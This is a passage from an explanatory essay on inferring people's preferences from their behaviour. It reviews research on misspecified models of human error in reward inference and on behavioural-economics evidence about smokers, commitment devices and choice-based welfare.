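Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. If they are right, the agreement is good news for anyone building a system to infer preferences, since it suggests that there are definite assumptions to build in.

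Stating the assumptions is harder. Judging that someone has pushed a door the wrong way feels effortless, but so does recognising a face, and programmers found it very difficult to write rules for recognising faces. Agreement is also least reliable where a helper most needs it. Nearly everyone agrees about the door, but Caplan and Alexander still disagree about the drinker after years of argument.

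### Looking inside the head

An observer could also look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet.

She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his manner that he probably has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and each explains the call equally well.

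Someone who could see her reasoning would know what she wanted. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or she might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half.

Reading the procedure itself avoids the theorem, which covers only behaviour, but researchers would have to know what the procedure's parts mean. In a computer program the label "chance of winning" might be misleading, and a brain has no labels. Researchers would have to work out which activity in the woman's brain represented her chance of winning, probably by checking it against what she did and said. As with addiction, they would also have to decide which processes express what she wants.

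Seeing how she played other hands would help too. If she called whenever she knew that Bob had the better cards, most people would conclude that she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works in practice, but point out that anyone who reasons this way is already assuming a great deal about how people pursue their aims.

### Using evolution to limit the planners

Knowledge of how humans evolved might narrow the range of plausible planners. Some psychologists treat apparent biases as the best use of limited mental effort in the environment where humans evolved, an approach called resource rationality. A researcher could work out which shortcuts would have served our ancestors well and use them to predict how people err now.

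Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this seems extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Christiano makes the same point about goals. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is reproductive success. An assistant that accepted this answer would treat a couple's use of contraception as a mistake.

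Resource rationality may still help model the planner if the goals come from elsewhere. Knowing that human memory is limited, for example, makes it more plausible that a gym member forgot to cancel. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that resource rationality gives little guidance on how to represent preferences. A reward function that scores one moment at a time can't easily express a wish to keep a promise.

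### Starting from goals that are already known

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is insufficient and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the observer already knows the rewards. The observer can then learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals and apply this when the goal is unknown. The paper describes an earlier study in which researchers estimated drivers' skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Few people would dispute that assumption, but an equally safe one is much harder to find for someone like Nora, because her friends may disagree about what she wants every time she smokes or refuses.

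## What a wrong model of error costs, and whether a better one can be learned

An observer has to assume some model of how a person errs, and no model she can write down will match a real person exactly. This would be tolerable if a slightly wrong model always led to only slightly wrong conclusions about what the person wants. Researchers have tested whether it does, mainly on simulated people, and the answer depends heavily on which part of the model is wrong.

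### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans warned that a system judged by its predictions can infer the wrong goal, as with the person who does 99 days of boring work for the sake of day 100. In 2017 they traced how such a mistake develops day by day. In their example, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A program estimates how much finishing is worth to her from whether she works or relaxes each day, with the unpleasantness of a day's work set at 1.

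One version of the program assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random errors. Such a person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains her nothing. After she relaxes for six days, the program assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes it on the ninth day, the program attributes the whole record to random error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second version, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

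Someone can care about a paper and still put it off. Suppose the finished paper is worth 2.5 to her, the reward comes a day after she does the work, and k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, but working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when she can no longer wait and does the work because 0.25 is better than nothing. On day six, a helper who relied on the first version might remove the paper from her calendar, when an earlier deadline would help her more.

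More detailed records might expose the mistake, because someone studying for an exam covers the syllabus, while someone reading for pleasure moves freely between topics. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but point out that a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. For example, programs that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words for years predicted the next word better than programs that used grammatical structure.

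The records also tend to leave out the goal. A website may record a student reading course notes on most days, but not the exam she passed or the internship that followed. Other records cover many people, each only briefly, so two people who behave differently could have different plans or be at different stages of the same one.

### Short sight on a frozen lake

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model of human error harms reward inference. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function. An experimenter who asked people what they wanted would first have to assume how their answers might be wrong.

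They simulated eight types of error, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and three forms of short sight. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions and acted in 20 small random environments. The observer watched up to 30 actions and updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored her by

−ln(probability she gives to the true reward function)

so lower scores are better. An observer who started with all 64 equally likely and learned nothing would score ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

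When the observer knew the type and degree of error, her score varied somewhat between types. Her score became far worse when she assumed everyone made Boltzmann errors, and this change was much larger than the differences between types. Sometimes she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her initial beliefs.

An example on a grid of 25 squares shows why. The grid represents a frozen lake with holes in the ice and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. A person who looks only four steps ahead heads for the bottom reward because the top one is farther away than that. A Boltzmann planner would probably do this only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, so an observer who assumes she is a Boltzmann planner overrates the bottom reward.

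For example, suppose the observer knows that the top reward is worth 4 and thinks five values for the bottom one are equally likely. The bottom reward is actually worth 1. She sees one trip to the bottom, and we can ignore the distances.

| Value of the bottom reward | Before the trip | If she assumes random errors (β = 1) | If she assumes short sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 (true) | 20% | 5% | 25% |
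| 2 | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 25% |

If the observer assumes the wrong planner, the probability she assigns to the person's true preferences drops from 20% to 5%. After five such trips it would be below one in 100,000, so more data would make her more confident in her mistake. She might then help the person reach the bottom reward faster, even though the person would much prefer the top one and only needs someone to point it out.

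Short sight can also make a person's preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows about it. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one either 1 or 0. A far-sighted person walks around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so the observer can't tell from her route what the smaller one is worth. A person who looks five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0.

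Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so the observer learned almost nothing about her reward function. The observer scored 1.383, where lower is better and learning nothing would score ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swung off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. This improved the observer's score to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

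Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect chooser always takes A whether she prefers it slightly or strongly, but a noisy one might take it 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues found that every type of error except loss aversion made inference easier than perfect rationality did when each type was at its best setting. Extreme settings often made inference harder.

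The observer doesn't need to know everything about the error. In many cases, she did much better than with the Boltzmann planner when she assumed the right type of error but the wrong degree. She also did better when she mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. For the woman with the unwritten paper, allowing for some form of short-sightedness may matter more than choosing the right one.

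### Mistaking what someone could have chosen

An observer can understand how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper, larger packet. An observer who assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

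This kind of mistake can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose a man's canteen sells only fried chicken and burgers, and he has a burger because it is the healthier of the two. Fried chicken scores 0 for health, a burger 1, soup 3 and salad 4. The observer thinks he is equally likely to want healthy food, in which case his reward is the score, or unhealthy food, in which case his reward is minus the score. She assumes he makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1.

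| What the observer thinks the canteen sells | Probability that he wants healthy food |
|---|---|
| Fried chicken and burgers (correct) | 73% |
| Fried chicken, burgers, soup and salad | 12% |
| Burgers, soup and salad | 4% |

The last list distorts the inference most because the burger is the least healthy thing on it, so the man seems to have chosen the least healthy option on purpose.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated landscapes containing lava, with simulated people who wanted to avoid lava and long walks. They measured an assistant's loss, meaning how much worse it did than an assistant that knew the person's real options. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake, and in most of them the mistake made little or no difference. When the assistant listed all the real options but wrongly added a better one, the average loss was 0.228. When it wrongly added a better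 one and also left out some of the real options, the average loss was 2.059.

In one of the bad cases, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. Every other route on the observer's list was shorter and had less lava, so she concluded that the person liked lava and long walks. A few such cases account for much of the average loss, and the worst loss was 24.7, so 24 trials can't establish the average precisely, but they do show that an observer can infer the opposite of what a person prefers.

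Some mistakes about options do no harm on average. If a person would make the same choice from a short list or a long one, the errors from assuming too few options and too many cancel out. Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer in doubt should assume too many. In the canteen, following this advice would raise the observer's estimate from 4% to 12%, which is an improvement but still leaves her favouring the wrong conclusion, so checking the menu would help her more.

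### Whether small mistakes stay small

The mismatches discussed so far were large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether assuming an almost correct planner guarantees an almost correct reward function. They measured the mismatch by the divergence between the assumed and true action probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

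In the worst case there is no such guarantee. In an example adapted from theirs, a woman who wants a cold room can set a heater dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer's planner describes her perfectly, except that people who want a cold room are a billion times more likely than the observer assumes to stop the dial within one interval near 0.7, a trillionth of the dial wide. This affects only about one setting in a thousand, so the assumed planner is nearly perfect. But if the woman stops the dial there, the observer infers that she likes the room warm, when the setting is almost proof that she wants it cold.

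Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, as with the dial, such a quirk exists for any set of observations. The mismatch can be arbitrarily small, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the observer saw.

They also prove a reassuring result for planners that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Take one action, and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter, the number the observer is trying to infer. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it can't fall and then rise again. They illustrate the idea with someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. If chocolate becomes more rewarding, she should never switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

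average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Halving the divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the observer's average error. That limit also depends on c, through the multiplier 2/c. For Boltzmann choices between two options with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.01 when someone chooses one option 99% of the time. If the observer has to allow for preferences that strong, c is about 0.01 and the multiplier is about 200.

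Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails in some simple problems. It can fail for a sophisticated person with present bias, even in a choice between chocolate and vanilla. Suppose a woman who buys a box of chocolates can eat one piece or the whole box at home. The whole box gives three times the pleasure of one piece, followed by a stomach ache the next day that lowers her utility by 16. With b = 0.5, she counts the ache as only 8 once the box is open. In the shop, the pleasure and the ache are both in the future, so she weighs them equally. Vanilla is always worth 2 to her.

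| Pleasure from one piece | What she would do at home | What the box is worth to her in the shop | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eat one piece | 1 | Vanilla |
| 3 | Eat one piece | 3 | Chocolate |
| 5 | Eat the whole box | 15 − 16 = −1 | Vanilla |

As chocolate becomes more rewarding, she switches to it, then goes back to vanilla because she no longer trusts herself with the box. An observer who sees her buy vanilla can't tell whether she doesn't care for chocolate or loves it. The bound doesn't help here, and foreseen temptation is one of the errors that observers most need to model correctly.

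Hong and colleagues simulated people who were impatient, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the mismatch between the assumed model and the simulated behaviour, with no sudden failures. The researchers also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways.

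The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the observer's planner step by step from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation. The observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging evidence from real human errors, but the case was simple. The unknown goal was a single number, the position of the pad, and the players had no conflicting preferences about landing on it.

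### Which mistakes a planner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in two reward functions, when an observer should care about which choices are best under each function. If one function favours A over B by 0.001 and another favours B over A by 0.001, the numbers are almost the same but the best choices are opposite. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function and do not make clear when log-concavity holds.

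Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the functions are opposites. They then work out exactly which mistakes are harmless under each standard planner. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann planner and wants the whole ranking to be right, the only harmless mistake is a wrong β. If she only needs to know what would be best for the person, the Boltzmann assumption is safe as long as the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best one most often. If she assumes perfect choice, no mistake is harmless.

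The second of these conditions is broad enough to cover much ordinary carelessness. It doesn't cover the shopper who reaches for the usual shelf 70% of the time, or a smoker who wants to quit but lights up most evenings, because the action each takes most often isn't the best one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny mistake about the discount factor can produce an error they call very large, at least 0.5 on their scale. Suppose the woman at the gym discounts exponentially at 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. At 0.90, an extra 1,000 for joining and a loss of about 1,111 one step later cancel out, so the observer can't tell whether her reward function includes them. At 0.91 they leave a net loss of about 11, which would outweigh everything else at stake in the example. If the observer's method happens to return a reward function that includes them, the observer will conclude that she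 shouldn't join.

An observer who is slightly wrong about where actions lead, such as how likely the woman's efforts are to succeed, also has no general guarantee.

These results describe the worst case. Anyone who knows that people don't gain 1,000 from signing a form can reject that reward function. Skalse and Abate also prove that small disturbances in behaviour can cause large errors, but they note that the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero. Such functions describe people who are almost indifferent, so a few changed choices reverse the inferred preference. These people lose little if the observer gets their preference wrong. In practice, a more accurate planner will usually help, but the observer can't assume that a nearly correct planner is safe without knowing what it gets wrong.

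### Learning how people err

Since observers keep choosing the wrong model of error, an alternative is to have a program learn one from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, begin with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that explained her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

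A program that can learn any planner whatever runs into the impossibility proof, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This still allows the program to conclude that a skilled person is trying to fail, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The program starts from a planner that chooses well and adjusts it together with the reward function.
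- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks, keeps it fixed, and then searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the others.

A 2019 study used a neural network as the planner, training it to turn a map and a set of rewards into a policy. The study tested this approach on simulated people with errors such as overconfidence, short sight and hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of error did better overall. Better networks might reduce that inaccuracy, so the finding could be out of date.

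The assumptions are a more lasting difficulty. Shah and colleagues call the first one strong, because people use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. The second set is no easier to accept for a smoker. If she smokes whenever she can, her behaviour is closest to optimal if she wants to smoke, so assuming that she is close to optimal amounts to assuming that she wants to smoke. Learning from tasks with known goals avoids this, but the observer would need tasks in which she errs as she does with cigarettes. Watching her find her way around a new city would probably reveal little about how she responds when someone offers her a cigarette.

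### Learning only how reliable someone is

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tried a more modest approach, keeping the Boltzmann planner and learning only β. In a calibration phase, they told people what to aim for, recorded their choices and found the β that best fitted those choices. They then used that β to infer goals they hadn't assigned.

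In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on four known reward functions, with five choices or demonstrations for each. When the simulated people made many errors, the fitted β gave much better inferences than the usual β = 1, and nearly as good as those from the true value. They report that fitting β also helped in a study with real people and with many kinds of systematic error.

They also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose someone chooses an option whose reward is 2 lower than that of the best one. With β = 1, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most e^(−2), or about 14%. With β = 5, it is at most e^(−10), less than one in 20,000, so a single mistake can be enough for the observer to rule out the true reward function. If β is too low, the observer learns more slowly but still considers the true reward function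 possible.

A fitted β can make the observer appropriately cautious, but it can't correct for errors that always go in the same direction. For the shopper who picks A over B 80% of the time, every β above zero implies that she prefers A, even if 70% of her choices are mistakes.

These were early results on small problems. More recent work focuses on particular sources of error. Attention-aware inverse planning, proposed in October 2025, uses a person's behaviour to estimate how her attention is biased. Work from May 2026 addresses how to learn from people who are still learning. Both give the observer a better model of how the person plans when she has overlooked something or hasn't yet mastered the task. Neither covers the smoker, whose error doesn't come from inattention or inexperience.

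### Discounting the judgements that look biased

Chatbot training usually uses one fixed β for every comparison, but β could vary between comparisons. For example, a language model could check each comparison and flag those where the rater's choice looks biased. Training would then use a lower β for the flagged comparisons, so those choices would count for less.

Suppose the raters' labels favour a biased answer over the correct one by three to one. With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann formula implies that the biased answer is better by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and training teaches the system to give it. Letting β vary between labels could reverse this. If the system starts out indifferent between the two answers, each label moves it towards the answer that label favours, in proportion to the label's β. The system then learns the correct answer only if the β of the biased labels is less than a third of the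 β of the correct ones.

So a variable β, unlike a single fitted β, could recover a preference that most of the choices contradict. But this would work only if the language model correctly identified which choices were biased. Researchers could check whether it does by using questions with known answers, such as sums.

No dataset can supply the right answers for akrasia or addiction. Suppose the system is learning from Nora, who refuses cigarettes at home and smokes at the bar. If the language model labelled her choices at the bar as distorted by temptation, the system would give those evenings less weight and infer that she prefers not to smoke. If it labelled her choices at home as inhibited by her upbringing, the system would infer that she prefers to smoke. To score either result, the researchers would already need to know which of Nora's evenings were mistakes, which is what the system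 is meant to find out.

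## Evidence and value judgements that favour one reading

Suppose Nora, who refuses cigarettes at home and smokes at the bar, tells her friends that she wants to quit. Most would conclude that smoking at the bar is the mistake. Under the impossibility proof, her statement is just more behaviour, so it can't settle whether they are right unless they also assume that she is a good judge of what she wants when she makes it. Some assumptions of this kind are much safer than others.

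### Stated wishes and regret

Taking Nora at her word favours the view that she prefers not to smoke. This assumes that she is sincere, which Caplan would doubt, and that "I want to quit" means she would rather not smoke tonight. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) report that about 73% of 781 smokers in the Philippines wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 18% wanted to stop now.

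A smoker with present bias would answer like this, because stopping later always looks better than stopping now. So would a consistent smoker who enjoys cigarettes at 30 and expects the harm to outweigh the enjoyment at 50. She does want to quit, and she isn't making a mistake by smoking this evening.

Regret seems harder to fake, but it tends to favour abstaining when the pleasure comes before the harm, whether or not the person made a mistake. A consistent smoker may rightly count a cigarette as a small gain when she lights it. By the next period the pleasure is over and only the harm is left, so she may well wish she hadn't smoked.

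Asking her whether she would do the same tomorrow would be more useful, because the present-biased smoker would say no and the consistent one would say yes.

### Choices made in advance

If Nora decides at noon that she won't smoke at nine, her decision is evidence that she prefers to quit, provided that people judge better in advance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a dispute about that assumption. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't yet interfered with it. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't resolve the dispute.

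Choosing in advance doesn't always produce a neutral judgement, because people's hunger when they choose can still influence them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, whatever time of day they would eat the snack.

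Nora's friends might ask her which of her choices should count, the one at noon or the one at the bar. But she has to answer before the evening, so she is again choosing in advance, and her answer can't show whether choosing in advance helps. Bernheim and Rangel add that her friends could then ask whether that answer should count, and so on without end. Frankfurt encountered the same regress with desires about desires.

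### Smokers who staked their savings

Paying for a commitment device is stronger evidence of what a person wants than talking, because it costs money. This interpretation relies on the assumption that a person who pays to make smoking expensive expects to smoke against her own wishes. Giné and colleagues worked with a bank on the island of Mindanao to test how many smokers would pay for such a device.

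The bank's staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. The smoker put in at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add more over six months, but couldn't take anything out. She then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned her money if she passed and gave it to charity if she failed.

Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, the average client had put in about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what she would have spent on cigarettes in that time. The main result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody still had money at stake. Depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test, about 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass.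 This comparison includes the large majority who turned the offer down, so the effect on the people who signed must have been a good deal bigger.

About two thirds of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They may have overestimated their willpower. Giné and colleagues also suggest that some understood the risk and paid to make a serious attempt, which could improve their chances of quitting eventually. Those who failed had made 7 deposits on average, against 21 for those who passed, so many had stopped depositing money long before the test.

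Demand for the contract also depended on how deposits were collected, which has little to do with wanting to quit. In the first town, the bank randomly decided whether a collector would visit each week or the client would have to bring deposits to a branch. The reported figures imply that more than a fifth of smokers signed when the offer included visits, compared with 4% when it didn't. The visits saved clients a trip and may have put some pressure on them. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody yet knows how much of the effect on smoking came from the stake rather than from contact with collectors.

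### Why most people turn such offers down

Caplan treated the modest size of stickK.com as a sign that few people have serious inner conflicts. (Dean Karlan, one of the three researchers, was the site's president when they published the study.) An 11% take-up could seem to support him, but a smoker can refuse the contract for several reasons. Suppose the stake is $11. Signing makes sense to her if

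(rise in her chance of quitting) × (value of quitting) > (chance of failing) × $11,

where the chances are the ones she gives herself.

| Smoker | Value of quitting | Her chance without the contract | Her chance with it | Expected gain | Expected loss | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | $0 | 0% | 0% | $0 | $11 | No |
| Naive | $50 | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 | No |
| Pessimistic | $50 | 10% | 20% | $5 | $8.80 | No |
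| Hopeful | $50 | 10% | 50% | $20 | $5.50 | Yes |

Low take-up shows that few smokers resemble the hopeful one, but it can't show how many of the others are contented, naive or pessimistic. The naive smoker wants to quit just as much as the hopeful one, but she turns the contract down because she thinks she doesn't need it.

Comparing people's forecasts with what they later do can be more informative. Among the smokers who refused the contract, 48% had said they would quit within six months. In the largest part of the experiment, only 11% to 18% of those who refused passed the test after a year, again depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take it. Some may have said what they thought the bank's staff wanted to hear. But if even half of those who said they would quit meant it, many of the refusals came from people who wanted to quit and were too confident about managing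 it alone.

A signature is also limited evidence. It shows that the smoker expects a conflict between what she wants now and what she will want later, but she signs in advance, so someone who distrusts advance choices can distrust this one too.

### Calm, full information and measured wellbeing

An observer could ask what Nora would choose with all the facts and a clear head. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, use a similar standard. Infante and colleagues quote them as describing bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

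The items on that list have very different effects. Complete information would separate false belief from preference, for example if someone told Alice about the nearer donut store. It probably wouldn't change much for a smoker who has already read the warning on the packet. A person with complete self-control does what she judges best, so an observer who applies that standard to Nora has already sided with her judgement over her craving.

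The observer can also infer Nora's preference from her wellbeing instead of her choices. He asks how satisfied she is with her life in periods when she smokes and in periods when she doesn't, and favours whichever she rates higher. This assumes that she wants whatever makes her feel better. But she may go to the bar to keep a grieving friend company, knowing that she would be happier at home, and it would be odd to call that a mistake.

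The ratings also shift with context. Infante and colleagues point to evidence that when people judge their lives, they give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. An interviewer who asked Nora about her cough first could get a different answer from one who began with her friends. Most data on happiness come from people's own reports, so replacing choice with happiness brings back the dependence on context that made choice hard to interpret. Bernheim likewise thinks that measuring wellbeing directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

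### Keeping only the choices made in good conditions

Bernheim and Rangel propose to infer a person's welfare directly from her choices, without assuming a hidden preference. They treat each choice as having two parts, the set of options and what they call an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting, such as the order of a list or when she decides, that may affect what she does but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf.

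To tell the two apart, they suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. Suppose a helper has to give Nora a red car or a green one. The colours mean the same as when she chooses, but "chosen by Nora at the bar" is no longer true, so it belongs to the setting.

Bernheim and Rangel then define option x as unambiguously chosen over option y if, in every setting that counts, she never chooses y when x is available. When her choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. They prove that this comparison can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that any comparison that ranks more options must sometimes contradict a choice she made.

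Nora's options are to smoke at nine or not to smoke at nine. At noon she chooses not to smoke, but at the bar she chooses to smoke. Neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other, so a helper who counts both choices can't say that either would be better for her. The method would still rank a cheap taxi home as better for her than an expensive one if she always chose the cheap one, wherever she was asked.

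Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made in settings that impair the decision. They imagine a man who picks x when he hears the options described, but y when he has to read part of the descriptions. If the room was dark, or a doctor finds that he is blind, most people would rely on his choice of x. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that cars come from the right. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect setting that conflicts with choices made in sound ones.

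Not smoking is better for Nora if a helper discards the choices she made at the bar, but smoking is better if he discards the choices she made at noon, because she was overthinking a pleasure she couldn't feel.

### Who decides what counts as impaired

Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to show that someone failed to notice an option, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the result of choosing it. Where the evidence is thin, they would rely on what reasonable people tend to agree on and label the setting "provisionally suspect". Anyone who disagrees can restore the discarded choices and check whether the conclusion changes.

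That procedure is sensible for the dark room, because everyone knows what reading requires. It is much harder to apply to Nora, who knows that there is a cigarette in front of her and what it will do to her. Bernheim and Rangel would still discard her choice if cues at the bar had distorted her brain's forecast of the reward. But whether the forecast is wrong depends on how good the cigarette really is for her, and people who trust in-the-moment choices would say that her response at the bar is the best measure of that.

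The decision also gives power to whoever makes it. For someone with severe dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. That seems humane for dementia, but a person wrongly put in this category loses any say in what counts as good for her. The danger is real, since homosexuality was once diagnosed as a mental disorder.

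A doctor, a relative and a cigarette company would probably draw the line for Nora in different places. Letting her draw it herself seems fairer, but someone still has to decide when to ask her.

### Whether there is a preference underneath

Many behavioural economists aim to go further than Bernheim and Rangel, by working out what a person would have preferred without her errors and then helping her get it. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose distortions must be removed to reveal what the agent wants. But psychologists can explain people's choices without assuming such an agent, and even if it existed, its preferences might not be coherent.

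In the main example, Joe takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is an imagined person who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one at the front, as Joe does. The cafeteria manager therefore can't find out what Joe really wants by working out what Joe would choose without his errors.

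Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets eating so much sugar, these ordinary facts about him show that he would rather have the fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by picturing Joe in front of a mirror, not hungry, looking at his waistline and regretting the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Joe cares about his health and about small pleasures, and how he balances them depends on where he is. Asking him which setting shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on the setting.

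Another way for defenders of purification to do without the inner agent is to define Joe's purified preferences as the ones he would have if he changed his attitudes as little as possible to make them consistent. If he intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires fruit, then he should intend to eat fruit. This standard is clear and makes no claims about hidden reasoning. But more than one small change can work. Nora could become consistent by not smoking at the bar, or by giving up her wish to quit.

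Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. People buying electricity want to pay less for the same supply, and if a complicated tariff leads them to pay more, few would say they preferred it. They also allow that a model with a far-sighted system and an impulsive one may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. This is a considerable concession because it covers many smokers. In the Philippines, 45% of those who received the bank's offer had tried to stop in the previous year. The objection shows that there may be no underlying preference, but it is more convincing for Joe's choice of lunch than for a smoker who has repeatedly tried to quit.

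This criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to most, since they never claim that a coherent preference exists and they accept gaps in the ranking. As a result, their method may give little guidance where it is most needed. Thoma (2020), who finds the attack on purification powerful, asks how economists can then measure people's welfare without imposing their own views on them.

### When a number sets the price

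Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students' valuation of a coffee mug depended on the question they were asked. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or money, so it would be hard to argue that one figure was the true value and the other a mistake.

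The social security number experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003 is an even harder case. People first treated their last two digits as a price in dollars, and those with higher digits then offered more for wine, chocolate and other goods. An irrelevant number that affects a judgement like this is called an anchor. The offers weren't random, though. As Bernheim and Rangel describe the general pattern, a person's choices follow the usual rules of consistency for any given anchor, and shift together when the anchor changes.

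They represent it with the formula

U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d × v(z)

where y is the money she keeps, z is the amount of wine, u and v are the values of each to her, and d is a weight that the anchor sets. Suppose that a low anchor makes a bottle worth $10 to someone and a high one makes it worth $25.

| Price of the bottle | With a low anchor | With a high anchor | Is buying better for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
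| $8 | Buys | Buys | Yes |
| $15 | Doesn't buy | Buys | Her choices don't say |
| $30 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | No |

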